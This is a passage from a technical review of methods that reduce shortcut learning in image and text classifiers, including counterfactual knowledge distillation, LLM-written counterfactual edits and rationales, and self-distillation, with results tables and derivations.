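$$\arg\max_{c} f(x+\delta)_c = y_{\text{target}}$$

Adjusting pixels directly would usually produce an adversarial example, an image that looks the same to a person but changes the student's answer. The search therefore adjusts the image through a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images, so that each step changes something visible. The search continues until the student gives the target answer a probability of 80%, because training on examples right at the student's decision boundary would hardly change the student.

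For this photograph, the generator faded the tag and left the hair unchanged. The student now answered "not blond", but the person was still blond, so the altered image went into the training set with the label "blond". After retraining, the researchers ran the generator on the same photograph again, and this time it changed the hair colour. The experiment ran for up to five rounds, or twelve for the strongest shortcuts, with 500 photographs in each round.

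When an edit changes the hair, the correct label is "not blond". The 2023 version added such images with their new label. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for a version that adds only the images in which the causal feature stayed the same. Delzer and Bender explain that the other images usually fall into groups that are already common.

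It is hard to decide when to stop because the validation data contain the same shortcut as the training data. Instead of validation accuracy, CFKD uses "feedback accuracy", the share of counterfactuals made from validation images for which the teacher agrees that the causal feature changed. In one CelebA experiment, feedback accuracy rose with accuracy on unbiased test data, while validation accuracy fell.

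### Why generated images help rare groups

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) is a simpler remedy that retrains only the student's last layer, using equal numbers of images from every group. It relies on the network already detecting the causal feature but giving it too little weight. The smallest group limits how many images DFR can use. Most of Delzer and Bender's experiments had 800 training images, with only 8 in each rare group, so DFR could use just 32 images across the four groups. The student had usually memorised all 32 already, so there was almost no error left to learn from.

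CFKD can add to the rare groups by altering images from the common ones. Suppose the task is to recognise smiles, and a watermark agrees with the label in 784 of the 800 training images. The generator makes four counterfactuals from each of the 784, and a quarter of them change only the watermark. This adds 784 images in which watermark and label disagree to the original 16, so the two kinds of image become almost equally common. The new images show hundreds of different faces.

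CFKD can also work when a rare group has no examples, a case where DFR can't be used. Bender and colleagues found that CFKD still improved students on two datasets where the shortcut matched the label in every training image. The generator could combine a face from one image with a watermark strength seen in others, and the teacher labeled the result, a combination absent from the training data.

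Extra images alone help much less. As a control, the researchers used the same kind of generative model to vary images at random, without targeting the student's decision. This raised average accuracy across groups from 51.1% to 54.9% on one dataset and from 51.3% to 63.1% on another, and had no effect on the other three.

### Results from 2025

The 2025 experiments used five datasets. "Squares" contains artificial images of a small square on a plain background, and Camelyon17 contains microscope images of tissue with and without breast cancer. In every dataset except Follicles, the researchers used 1,000 images and made the shortcut agree with the label about 98% of the time. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four combinations of label and shortcut.

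| Dataset | Causal feature | Shortcut | Uncorrected student | Best other method | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of the square | Brightness of the background | 51.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| CelebA Smiling | Smile | Opacity of a watermark | 51.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| CelebA Blond | Hair colour | Gender | 72.7% | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| Camelyon17 | Cancer cells | Hospital's colour cast | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
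| Follicles | Layers of granulosa cells | Follicle size | 65.9% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

The other methods were random image variation, DFR, group DRO, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC. The last two look for a direction in the network's internal features that corresponds to the shortcut. P-ClArC removes that direction from every image's features, and RR-ClArC retrains the student with a penalty for being sensitive to it. RR-ClArC was the best of the alternatives on Camelyon17 and Follicles.

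CFKD's advantage was smaller with a pretrained student. On Camelyon17, Bender and colleagues also tested a simple classifier on top of UNI, a large network pretrained on pathology images. CFKD raised its average accuracy from 70.6% to 75.2%, and DFR reached 73.6%. With a small network trained from scratch, CFKD raised average accuracy from 55.3% to 78.7%, and DFR reached 71.9%.

### The 2026 comparison

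The 2025 paper reports averages over the groups, and the worst-group accuracies come from Delzer and Bender's 2026 reproducibility study. The study is not an independent check, because both of them worked on the 2025 paper and Bender is the first author of both CFKD papers. Its average scores for CFKD are identical to the 2025 figures in all five settings that the papers share, which suggests that these are the same runs. The study does add four new settings.

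In the "symmetric" settings, the shortcut matches the label in 98% of each class, so there are two rare groups. In the "asymmetric" settings, one class is split evenly between the two shortcut values and the other is split 98% to 2%, so there is one rare group. Follicles keeps its natural proportions. The methods that need group labels received the true labels.

| Worst-group accuracy | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
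|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8% | 88.3% | 53.6% | 37.3% | 50.3% | 4.8% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0% | 78.0% | 81.0% | 63.0% | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3% | 51.2% | 32.6% | 27.6% | 4.8% | 34.1% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0% | 84.4% | 65.4% | 14.3% | 42.7% | 1.5% |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2% | 52.1% | 55.8% | 38.8% | 39.4% | 35.8% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6% | 67.9% | 66.1% | 55.8% | 43.0% | 41.8% |
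| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2% | 45.9% | 68.7% | 62.6% | 53.9% | 23.0% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1% | 36.2% | 54.9% | 65.3% | 75.6% | 60.5% |
| Follicles | 48.1% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 70.8% |

CFKD has the highest average accuracy in six of the nine settings but the highest worst-group accuracy in only four. Its mean worst-group accuracy across all nine is 63.4%, compared with 60.5% for RR-ClArC and 48.4% for group DRO. It does best on the artificial squares and the watermarked faces, where the shortcut is easy to see and alter.

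CFKD's results were weaker on the medical images. On asymmetric Camelyon17, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender inspected the generated images but couldn't find the cause. The images looked plausible, but the researchers lacked the expert knowledge of tissue to tell whether an edit had changed the signs of cancer. On Follicles, DFR had the best worst-group score. The test set has only about 150 images, though, so a few different predictions could change the ranking.

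The study's conditions put DFR at a disadvantage. DFR's developers recommend using images that the student has not trained on, but Delzer and Bender gave every method the same small training set. DFR did better on Follicles, where it had 93 images per group, than in most other settings. Its average accuracy on that dataset was 73.3% in the 2025 paper, more than 10 points behind CFKD, and 82.7% in the 2026 study, where the gap was 1.2 points.

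CFKD has a practical advantage when the groups are unlabelled. Delzer and Bender tried to infer the labels with SpRAy, a method that clusters heat maps to find images the student treats alike. They obtained usable labels in only five of the nine settings, even after extensive tuning and manual clustering. On symmetric Smiling, RR-ClArC's worst-group accuracy fell from 32.6% with true labels to 12.6% with inferred ones. CFKD uses no group labels, so its scores did not change.

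All of these experiments used one small network architecture, two-class tasks and one deliberately chosen shortcut at a time. The researchers treat the results as practical trends rather than a firm ranking.

### When the teacher is wrong

In most of these experiments the teacher was an "oracle", a second network trained on data without the shortcut. This makes large tests repeatable, but it is unrealistic because, as Bender and colleagues acknowledged in 2023, anyone with such data should train the student on it directly.

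The oracle also complicates the comparison with other methods. Bender and colleagues argued in 2025 that CFKD was at a disadvantage because its competitors received perfect group labels. But CFKD received feedback from a network trained on unbiased data, and this feedback also provides information that the student's training set lacks. The experiments don't show which kind of information helps more.

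Some evidence suggests that people can replace the oracle. In a test on Squares with a weaker shortcut, one round of CFKD improved the student whether the verdicts came from a person, an oracle or a program that checked which part of the image had changed, though the oracle helped most. A teacher that accepted or rejected images at random reduced the student's accuracy to chance, so the benefit depended on the verdicts. However, judging whether a square got brighter is easy, and the Camelyon17 failure shows that judging changes in tissue can be much harder.

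In the 2025 version, if the teacher wrongly decides that the hair colour changed, CFKD discards a useful image. If the teacher misses a real change, an image of a person who is no longer blond enters the training data with the label "blond".

The second mistake matters more as the student improves. Suppose the teacher is right 91% of the time on both kinds of edit, and let p be the share of edits that change only the shortcut. The share of added images with a wrong label is then

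$$\frac{0.09(1-p)}{0.91p + 0.09(1-p)}$$

When p is one half, 9% of the added images have wrong labels. Once the student has mostly stopped using the shortcut and p has fallen to one tenth, 47% do, although far fewer images are added by then. Bender and colleagues argued in 2023 that CFKD tolerates teacher errors as well as ordinary training tolerates wrong labels. That argument fits their original version, which kept every counterfactual and so would have 9% wrong labels throughout, but it fits the later version less well.

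A teacher that shares the student's bias is harder to detect. If the teacher also treats a bold watermark as a sign of smiling, it will accept an edit that changes only the watermark. The 2025 version then discards the image, so the student keeps the shortcut. The 2023 version would add the image with the wrong label and strengthen the shortcut. In both cases feedback accuracy would be high, because it measures agreement with the teacher.

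### What the generator can miss

CFKD can correct only what the generator shows the teacher. Bender and colleagues tested this in 2025 by replacing their generator, SCE, with three older ones. SCE first trains a smoother imitation of the student, which makes the search for an edit less likely to get stuck. It also limits each edit to one feature and blocks changes it has already made when it edits the same image again.

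| Generator used for CFKD, average group accuracy | Smiling | Squares | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (uncorrected student) | 51.4% | 51.1% | 55.3% |
| ACE | 79.4% | 51.1% | 55.3% |
| DiME | 62.1% | 51.1% | 48.4% |
| FastDiME | 60.6% | 88.1% | 50.8% |
| SCE | 79.6% | 94.5% | 78.7% |

ACE worked as well as SCE when the shortcut was a small watermark but did not help on Squares, where the shortcut is the whole background. The paper reports that some older generators favour features covering few pixels, which would explain this. If a generator can't produce an edit that changes the shortcut, the teacher has no such edit to correct.

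An edit that changes several features at once can also hide the shortcut. In CelebA Blond, most blond people are women and most others are men. If the generator turns a blond woman into a dark-haired man, the student changes its answer and the teacher correctly agrees that the hair colour changed. But dark-haired men are already common in the data, so the edit adds no example of a blond man or a dark-haired woman. The 2025 version would discard the image without revealing the student's reliance on gender.

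An edit can also fail by weakening the causal feature without removing it. The image keeps its label, and the student learns to rely less on a feature that matters. Incomplete edits in text cause a related problem, although there the damage came from causal features that the workers had not edited.

Datasets may also contain shortcuts that nobody is looking for. When Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to find groups in Camelyon17, it clustered some images by a black bar that appeared only in images of healthy tissue. In CelebA Blond, it often grouped people by background colour instead of gender. These features had no labels, so the test scores don't measure whether CFKD removed any reliance on them. A student with high worst-group accuracy has stopped depending on the shortcut being tested but may still depend on others.

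### A faster generator

Generating the images takes more computation than any other part of CFKD. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) replaces the step-by-step search with a single calculation. Its generator, DiDAE, uses a pretrained network such as CLIP to turn an image into a list of numbers, z. It then changes z along a chosen direction v, which ideally corresponds to a single feature such as hair colour, and a diffusion model turns the result back into an image.

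To find how far to move, DiDAE approximates the student by a linear score, wᵀz, whose sign gives the predicted class. The edited version is

$$z' = z - \frac{2\,w^{\top}z}{w^{\top}v}\,v$$

Multiplying both sides by wᵀ gives wᵀz′ = −wᵀz, so a score of +3 becomes −3 and the prediction flips. Repeating the calculation with other directions produces a separate counterfactual for each feature. If the student barely uses a feature, wᵀv is close to zero and the required change becomes very large, possibly too large for the diffusion model to generate a realistic image.

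On the same type of processor, DiDAE made about 12 counterfactuals per second from CelebA photographs, and SCE made about 0.02. At those rates, four counterfactuals for each of 1,000 images would take under six minutes with DiDAE and more than two days with SCE. SCE also struggles to make more than two different edits per image because it blocks the regions it has already changed, whereas DiDAE can alter features in the same part of the image.

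The new generator also reduces the teacher's work. Since each direction is meant to change the same feature in every image, the teacher can judge each direction once. With 20 directions, five students and 100 counterfactuals per direction, the teacher makes 20 judgements instead of 10,000. If a dataset already has labels for attributes such as hair colour and gender, DiDAE can align its directions with them and make the judgements automatically. But those labels are close to the group labels that CFKD was meant to work without. Directions found without labels may mix features. On Squares, for example, the method did not fully separate horizontal from vertical position.

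DiDAE's edits were less reliable. On CelebA Blond, 42% of them changed the answers of both the student and a second network trained to imitate it, compared with 92% for SCE. Checking the second network is meant to exclude adversarial examples. Students corrected with DiDAE were still nearly as accurate as those corrected with SCE, with average group accuracies of 91.9% against 94.5% on Squares and 78.3% against 79.1% on CelebA Blond. Bender and Morik did not test DiDAE on the medical datasets, where CFKD had the most trouble.

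### Training with the target label instead

CFKD keeps an image's original label when an edit changes only the shortcut. Sadiku and colleagues (2025) made the apparently opposite choice, labelling plausible counterfactuals with the class the classifier predicted after the edit, and found that training on them can also reduce reliance on shortcuts.

Both results are possible because edits differ in what they change. Suppose a dataset has two classes, the causal feature always matches the label, and the shortcut matches it 98% of the time. Every image gets one edited copy with the opposite label. If 80% of the edits change only the causal feature and 20% change only the shortcut, then over originals and copies together the two features match the label this often:

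$$\text{causal: } \frac{1.00 + 0.80}{2} = 0.90$$

$$\text{shortcut: } \frac{0.98 + (0.80\times0.02 + 0.20\times0.98)}{2} = 0.596$$

The shortcut loses most of its predictive value even though a fifth of the copies have the wrong label. If four fifths have the wrong label instead, the causal feature matches the label 60% of the time and the shortcut matches it 88.4% of the time, so training on the copies encourages the student to rely on the shortcut.

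The induced label is therefore a reasonable choice when most edits change the causal feature. Requiring edits to look plausible may help by excluding invisible changes, but it doesn't guarantee that the causal feature changes, since a photograph with a faded copyright tag also looks plausible. If a student relies almost entirely on the tag, most edits are likely to alter the tag instead, so someone has to check them. In the 2023 version of CFKD, the teacher chose between the two labels for each image.

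## Counterfactual examples and rationales written by large models for small ones

CFKD needed an image generator to make edits and a teacher to judge them. With text, a large language model can write the edits and aim each one at a chosen label. To train small students, some researchers have a large model edit the input, as crowd workers did with film reviews. Others keep the question unchanged and have the large model write a rationale, a few sentences of reasoning, that leads to a different answer. Such rationales are meant to make a student's answer depend on its written reasoning instead of on a memorised link between question and answer.

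### Edits from GPT-3, checked by a classifier

*DISCO* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022), an early method of the first type, uses GPT-3 to edit premises from the SNLI inference dataset. For example, the premise "a woman is reading on a train" entails the hypothesis "a woman is on public transport". A parser splits the premise into phrases, and a program blanks out one phrase at a time. To get a contradiction, the program prompts GPT-3 to fill the blank so that the hypothesis becomes false. GPT-3 might replace "on a train" with "in her own bed". Because the phrase that matters isn't known in advance, the program tries them all and collects more edits than are needed.

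Simple rules then discard edits that add a common negation word or overlap too much with the hypothesis, the two shortcuts that human editors had strengthened. Next, a classifier called DeBERTa-v2 checks the remaining edits. For a premise P, its edited version P′, a hypothesis H and the new label l′, it measures how far the edit moved the probability of the new label:

$$\Delta = p(l'\mid P',H) - p(l'\mid P,H)$$

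The program keeps edits with a large shift, Δ. Chen and colleagues call this classifier the teacher, but it only selects the student's training examples, and the student is never trained to match its probabilities. If the classifier's predictions depended only on the hypothesis, Δ would be zero for every edit, and none would pass. Every pair that passes gives the same hypothesis two different labels, as the human-edited premises did.

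Three annotators labelled each of about 500 edits, and their majority label matched the intended one 83.1% of the time, compared with 82.6% for human edits. GPT-3 was worse than people at turning an entailed hypothesis into a contradicted one, succeeding 78.5% of the time compared with 86.4%. Its edits were much less repetitive than the human ones.

Chen and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large (355 million parameters) on several datasets. The table averages their individual test scores. HANS, one of the seven robustness tests, checks whether a model treats word overlap as a sign of entailment.

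| Training data | Examples | Seven robustness tests | HANS alone | Three unfamiliar datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of SNLI | 100,000 | 74.8% | 65.8% | 76.8% |
| Sample plus human edits | 108,330 | 77.8% | 65.5% | 76.9% |
| Sample plus DISCO | 165,418 | 79.9% | 70.1% | 79.5% |
| DISCO alone | 75,000 | 79.9% | 70.7% | 79.3% |
| All of SNLI | 549,367 | 75.9% | 73.1% | 73.7% |

Adding DISCO data raised the robustness average by 5.1 points. (The paper's summary gives 6.5 points, which does not match its individual scores.) Using all of SNLI raised it by only 1.1 points, so the amount of data cannot explain the gain. However, all of SNLI did better than DISCO on HANS, so the edits did not work best against every shortcut.

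Some of the improvement may come from learning patterns in GPT-3's edits, since students gained most when the training and test edits came from the same source, whether people or GPT-3. Chen and colleagues also counted how often a student labelled both members of a pair correctly. Training on DISCO data raised this score by 5.0 points on human-edited pairs, and by 9.2 and 8.4 points on two test sets edited by GPT-3. Training on human edits raised it by 4.5 points on human-edited pairs and by 3.0 to 3.5 points on the GPT-3 sets.

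### Why examples near the boundary go further

DISCO used tens of thousands of examples, while Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) used between 8 and 512 in *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations*. They argue that if a small change to an input flips the teacher's answer, the change must have crossed the teacher's decision boundary (the line between inputs it labels differently), and so shows roughly where that boundary is.

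Suppose the only feature of a film review is a sentiment score from 0 to 10, and the teacher labels everything above 6.2 as positive. A student is trained on four reviews, with scores of 1, 3, 8 and 9. The teacher labels the first two negative and the last two positive, so the student can infer only that the boundary is between 3 and 8. If counterfactuals of the reviews at 3 and 8 replace the reviews at 1 and 9, the student still has four examples, but they can locate the boundary much more precisely. The smallest change that makes the 3 positive might move it to 6.3, and the smallest change that makes the 8 negative might move it to 6.1, so the boundary must be between 6.1 and 6.3. It would take about 100 reviews drawn at random along the scale to narrow the range this far.

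Hamman and colleagues make the same point with Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can pin down a model's parameters. For logistic regression, an example x to which the teacher gives a positive probability p contributes

$$p(1-p)\,x x^{\top}$$

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at the boundary, where p is 0.5, and 0.0099 where p is 0.99, so an example at the boundary counts about 25 times as much as a confident one of similar size. This derivation assumes that the teacher's probabilities are correct. A second result, for more complex models, assumes instead that the student matches the teacher exactly on every pair. If the two members of each pair are at most α apart, and every point on either boundary is within ε of a point where a pair crosses that boundary, then the teacher's and student's boundaries are at most α + ε apart.

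In the experiments, GPT-4o rewrote each example to reverse its label with as few changes as possible, and the program kept rewrites that flipped the teacher's prediction. Unlike in DISCO, the student also learned to match the teacher's probabilities. The main teacher was a DeBERTa-v3 model with about 100 million parameters, and the student in the table had 44 million. Both methods used the same number of examples, but half of those in the counterfactual method were rewrites.

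| Test accuracy, ordinary / with counterfactuals | 8 examples | 64 examples | 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 67.1% / 75.8% | 78.9% / 81.2% | 84.6% / 86.0% |
| IMDb reviews | 71.4% / 83.5% | 89.6% / 89.9% | 91.7% / 91.3% |
| Twitter sentiment | 58.0% / 62.9% | 69.0% / 75.4% | 80.2% / 78.4% |
| Grammatical acceptability | 69.3% / 73.9% | 74.7% / 76.9% | 77.1% / 79.1% |

The gains were largest with few examples and had mostly disappeared with 512 examples. Hamman and colleagues also distilled a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters into one with 0.5 billion. With eight examples, counterfactuals raised accuracy on Yelp reviews from 68.4% to 74.5% but barely changed accuracy on grammatical acceptability.

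The boundary explanation fits these experiments only loosely. One of the paper's examples changes "I loved the movie" to "I hated the movie". This one-word edit moves the review from one end of the sentiment scale to the other, so the pair gives little information about where the boundary lies. The pair is still useful because, like the human edits, it shows which word mattered. Of the two benefits, this is the one that could reduce reliance on a shortcut. Hamman and colleagues suggest that their method may do so, but the accuracies above come from ordinary test sets, where any shortcut in the training data probably still works.

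### Changing the passage in question answering

*COFFEQA* (Kehelella and Dutta, 2026) extends the approach to questions about a passage, where the answer is free text rather than one of two labels. A student can answer from the passage or from what it memorised in pretraining, and memory is a shortcut when the passage has changed. The method therefore keeps the question and edits the passage. For example, if a passage says that a treaty was signed in Vienna, GPT-4o-mini might propose Prague instead and rewrite the passage to match, so that the answer to "Where was the treaty signed?" becomes Prague.

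The teacher then checks each edit. The check combines the teacher's loss L on the new answer A′, with and without the edited passage C′, and the word overlap (F1) between the new answer and the teacher's own answer Â:

$$\mathrm{CFD} = \frac{L(A'\mid Q,C')\,/\,L(A'\mid Q)}{\mathrm{F1}(\hat{A},A')+\delta}$$

Q is the question, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the teacher's loss on "Prague" is 4.0 without the passage and 0.4 with it, and the teacher answers "Prague". The score is then about 0.1, which is below the chosen limit of 0.3, so the program keeps the edit. If the loss without the passage had been 0.5, the score would be about 0.8, and the program would reject the edit because the teacher could nearly guess the answer from the question alone.

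Kehelella and Dutta distilled T5-Large (770 million parameters) into T5-Base (220 million), and a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters into one with 1.5 billion. They used 16 to 256 examples, half of them edited. The table gives F1 scores averaged over these numbers of examples.

| Test passages | T5: ordinary | T5: COFFEQA | Qwen2.5: ordinary | Qwen2.5: COFFEQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five familiar datasets | 66.4 | 69.3 | 66.2 | 67.7 |
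| Three unfamiliar datasets | 53.4 | 54.5 | 57.1 | 57.8 |
| Familiar datasets with the answer replaced | 66.7 | 69.6 | 49.2 | 53.6 |

The last row comes closest to a test of the shortcut, because a student that answers from memory will give the old answer. The T5 student gained 2.8 points on changed passages and 2.9 on unchanged ones, which suggests more efficient learning in general rather than greater reliance on the passage. The Qwen2.5 student gained 4.3 points on changed passages but only 1.5 on unchanged ones, so it probably learned to rely more on the passage. However, the test edits resemble the training edits, since both replace one name, place or number with another of the same type.

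The baseline in these comparisons was also unusually weak. Both methods started with the examples the teacher was least certain about, which Kehelella and Dutta show make poor training data on their own. In a separate experiment, students trained on 100 ordinary examples from the least certain third gave exactly the right answer 56.9% of the time, compared with about 67% for students trained on 100 examples from the other two thirds. COFFEQA's T5 students scored 62.9% with 64 examples and 59.7% with 128. The experiments are not closely matched, but they suggest that choosing easier ordinary examples could help more than adding counterfactuals to difficult ones.

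This result also complicates the Fisher information argument that uncertain examples should be the most valuable. That argument depends on the teacher's probabilities being correct. A real teacher may be uncertain because it misread the passage or the question is ambiguous, and the student then learns from an unreliable target.

### Wrong labels and shared blind spots

Large models sometimes write counterfactual edits whose new labels are wrong. *Dually Self-Improved Counterfactual Data Augmentation Using Large Language Model* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces its method with a premise in which a man is talking to a woman and a hypothesis that the two are discussing something. Replacing "talking to" with "walking with" in the premise is supposed to change the label from entailment to contradiction. But people can talk while they walk, so the edited premise neither entails nor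 contradicts the hypothesis.

A filter removes a large model's labeling mistakes only if it doesn't make the same mistakes. Suppose a large model writes 1,000 edits and 200 have wrong labels. A filter that accepts 90% of the good edits and 20% of the bad ones passes 720 good and 40 bad, so 5% of the training edits are wrong. But if 150 of the wrong labels come from a shortcut that the filter also relies on, and it accepts 90% of those edits and 20% of the other 50, it passes 145 bad edits. Then 17% of the training edits are wrong, only slightly below the 20% before filtering.

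Zhang and colleagues' method is especially open to this problem because the model that needs correcting also guides the corrections. They use the attention weights of a trained RoBERTa classifier, which show how strongly it connects parts of the text, to pick three phrases to edit. A Qwen2.5 model rewrites the phrases, and the classifier scores the rewrites by the same shift in probability that DISCO used. They then train the Qwen2.5 model on about 25,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring rewrites so that it produces more like the high-scoring ones. If the classifier relies on a shortcut, it may choose the shortcut's words for editing and give high scores to rewrites that exploit it. The Qwen2.5 model's knowledge of language is a partial safeguard, since that model proposes the rewrites.

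The results were still good on ordinary tests. On a difficult part of SNLI, the classifier's F1 score rose from 58.3 to 61.4 with edits from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and to 64.9 with edits from a 14-billion-parameter one. DISCO's procedure gave 59.3 with the smaller model. The new method also raised the share of edits that achieved their intended label from 61% to 80%, but the classifier that judged this had also scored the rewrites in training. Giving the edits less weight than the original examples worked best. With the larger model's edits, F1 fell from 64.9 to 60.9 when edits and originals had equal weight.

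A filter can also discard the most useful edits. If a teacher labels every horror film negative and GPT-4o changes "a terrible horror film" to "a wonderful horror film", the teacher still answers "negative", so the method of Hamman and colleagues rejects the edit. That edit would have shown the student that "horror" doesn't determine the label. CFKD trained on the model's mistakes, whereas this filter keeps only edits to which the teacher already gives the intended label.

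Rejecting the others makes sense if the student will be trained to copy the teacher's probabilities, because the teacher's prediction would contradict the new label. But it also leaves little evidence against the teacher's shortcuts in the student's training data. The Qwen2.5 teacher in COFFEQA had such a weakness. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, its F1 score was 76.4 with ordinary passages and 32.2 when the answer in the passage had been replaced. An edited passage could enter the student's training data only if the teacher gave the new answer.

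A very strict filter can remove almost all the benefit of the edits, as happened when Kehelella and Dutta lowered the limit on their score from 0.3 to 0.1 on TriviaQA.

### Rationales for wrong answers

A student that writes out its reasoning before answering may still ignore that reasoning. If certain questions usually go with certain answers, the student can rely on that association instead of the rationale. *SCOTT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by training the student to change its answer when the rationale changes.

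The teacher's rationales need to be good for this to work. When Wang and colleagues examined 100 rationales from GPT-3, 42% added nothing to the question and 37% did not justify the answer. For the question "Would someone with back pain enjoy picking strawberries?", the teacher's ordinary output pointed out that the back is part of the body and is not a fruit. SCOTT therefore favours words that become more likely when the teacher knows the right answer. For each possible next token t, it adds a bonus to the usual score:

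$$\log P(t\mid a^*) + \log\frac{P(t\mid a^*)}{P(t\mid a')}$$

Here a* is the right answer and a′ is a wrong one or a blank. Both probabilities also depend on the question and the text so far. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.20 with either answer, and another has 0.15 with the right answer and 0.03 with the wrong one. The second token scores higher (−0.29, compared with −1.61 for the first), so the teacher writes it. On the strawberry question, this method produced a rationale about needing the spine to support the body. In a human evaluation on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the share of rationales that supported their answer rose from 48% to 63%.

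The counterfactual step gives the teacher a wrong answer as if it were right. Told that the answer to the strawberry question is "yes", the teacher might write that gentle outdoor exercise relieves back pain. The student then receives the question and this rationale, and it must output "yes". With q for the question and r′ for the misleading rationale, the training loss is

$$L = -\sum_i \log P(t_i\mid q,t_{<i}) \;-\; \sum_{t_i\in a'}\log P(t_i\mid q,r',t_{<i})$$

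The first sum trains the student to write the good rationale and the right answer. The second covers only the tokens of the wrong answer, so the student does not learn to write misleading rationales. If the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.1 after reading a misleading rationale, this part of the loss is 2.30, and at 0.9 it is 0.11. The same question now appears with both answers, and the rationale determines which one the student should give.

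This design leaves a shortcut open on yes-or-no questions. A keyword marks each example as factual or counterfactual so that the student can distinguish the two tasks. The student could reverse its usual answer whenever the counterfactual keyword appears, without using the rationale. Questions with five options are safer because the keyword doesn't indicate which of the four wrong answers to give.

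Wang and colleagues used GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, as the teacher and a T5 model with 3 billion as the student, on four question-answering datasets. They measured faithfulness by how much the student's rationale helped another model predict the student's answer. If the rationale raises the other model's accuracy from 60% to 75%, the score is 15 points. Students scored higher when they learned from the better rationales, and counterfactual training raised their scores further. Larger students were more accurate but less faithful, and the method improved faithfulness at every size tested.

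A high score shows that the rationale reveals the answer, but the student's answer may have been fixed before it wrote the rationale. Wang and colleagues tested this more directly by replacing half the rationale's words at random and measuring how much accuracy fell. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset, a student trained on human-written rationales lost only 1.1 points, so its answers depended little on its own rationales. Students with counterfactual training lost more, showing that their answers depended more on them.

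The distilled students were about equally accurate, and those trained on human-written rationales were slightly more accurate. Wang and colleagues attribute that advantage to the shortcut from question to answer, which still works on these test sets. Greater faithfulness doesn't make the reasoning correct, because a student that follows its rationale will also follow a bad one, and it may use a shortcut when it writes the rationale.

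### Counterfactual training compared with other methods

A later study, *Honey, I Shrunk the Language Model* (Hendriks, Spitzer and colleagues, 2025), however, found counterfactual training less accurate than multitask training, in which the student learns to answer and to explain as separate tasks. The students were T5 models with 220 and 770 million parameters, trained on CommonsenseQA with LLaMA-2-13B as the teacher. The gap was 12.7 points for the smaller student and 6.2 points for the larger one. Combining the two methods lowered the smaller student's accuracy by 4.7 points relative to multitask training alone and made no significant difference to the larger student's.

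Hendriks and colleagues also asked 117 people to rate the students' explanations on qualities such as plausibility and completeness. On a five-point scale, multitask training scored 0.14 points higher than counterfactual training, and combining the two did not raise the score further. The highest-rated explanations came from students trained with both methods on rationales that the teacher had criticised and revised. These explanations scored 0.28 points higher than those from counterfactual training alone.

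Hendriks and colleagues say that this contradicts SCOTT's findings, but the two studies measured different things. People rated how good an explanation seemed, while SCOTT tested whether the student's answer depended on the explanation. A student can recall an answer through a shortcut and then give a convincing explanation that played no part in its choice. The accuracy results are a stronger objection, because they suggest that learning to follow misleading rationales can take up capacity that a small student needs for the task. But the two training methods also differ in how the student produces its answers, so the counterfactual examples may not account for the whole gap.

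## Classifiers that learn from their own predictions, layers or checkpoints

Edited examples and rationales give a student new information, but someone has to write and check them. Self-distillation avoids that work by reusing the training data. However, if the teacher recognises cows by the grass around them, the student minimises its loss by matching the teacher's predictions on every training photograph, so training does not discourage the shortcut. To weaken the shortcut, a method has to change the student's target.

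### What plain self-distillation does

Plain self-distillation often raises accuracy all the same. Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, point out that it adds no new information about the task, and they explain the gain as stronger regularisation. They studied regression with a penalty on complicated functions. In that setting the training labels are a sum of patterns, and each round of training shrinks the strength z of pattern k:

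$$z_k \;\rightarrow\; \frac{d_k}{c+d_k}\,z_k$$

Here d is large for patterns that are penalized lightly, and c is larger when the penalty has more weight. In practice c changes between rounds, but if it stayed at 1, a pattern with d = 9 would keep 90% of its strength in each round and a pattern with d = 1 would keep 50%. After ordinary training and two rounds of self-distillation, 73% of the first pattern and 12.5% of the second would remain. A few rounds can remove noise that the model had fitted, but too many also remove useful patterns.

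The formula gives more weight to easy patterns, whether or not they are causal. If the background is the pattern with d = 9 and the animal's shape is the one with d = 1, and both start equally strong, the background is 1.8 times as strong as the shape after ordinary training. Two rounds of self-distillation raise the ratio to 5.8.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, attribute the gain to the structure of the data. Suppose a network can recognise a car by its wheels or by its headlights. Networks that start from different random weights may learn different features, and averaging their predictions combines these features. In self-distillation, the student learns one feature because of its own starting weights and can pick up another by matching the teacher.

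For a simple two-layer network, Allen-Zhu and Li proved that the test error is about 0.5μ for a single network and at most 0.26μ after self-distillation, where μ depends on the data. A rough calculation gives similar numbers if a share μ of the test images shows only one of the two features and each network has learned one of them at random. A single network then fails on half of these images, and two networks together fail on a quarter. In experiments on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, self-distillation raised a 34-layer network's accuracy from 71.66% to 73.14%.

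This theory doesn't distinguish causal features from shortcuts either, since grass and horns are equally good signs of a cow if both predict the label in training. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) describes the theory as one in which distillation forces the student to learn extra features from the teacher. A student that would have relied on horns can therefore learn to use grass as well. If grass is so easy to learn that both networks rely on it, there may be no other feature to combine with it.

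### Lower confidence where a shortcut is enough

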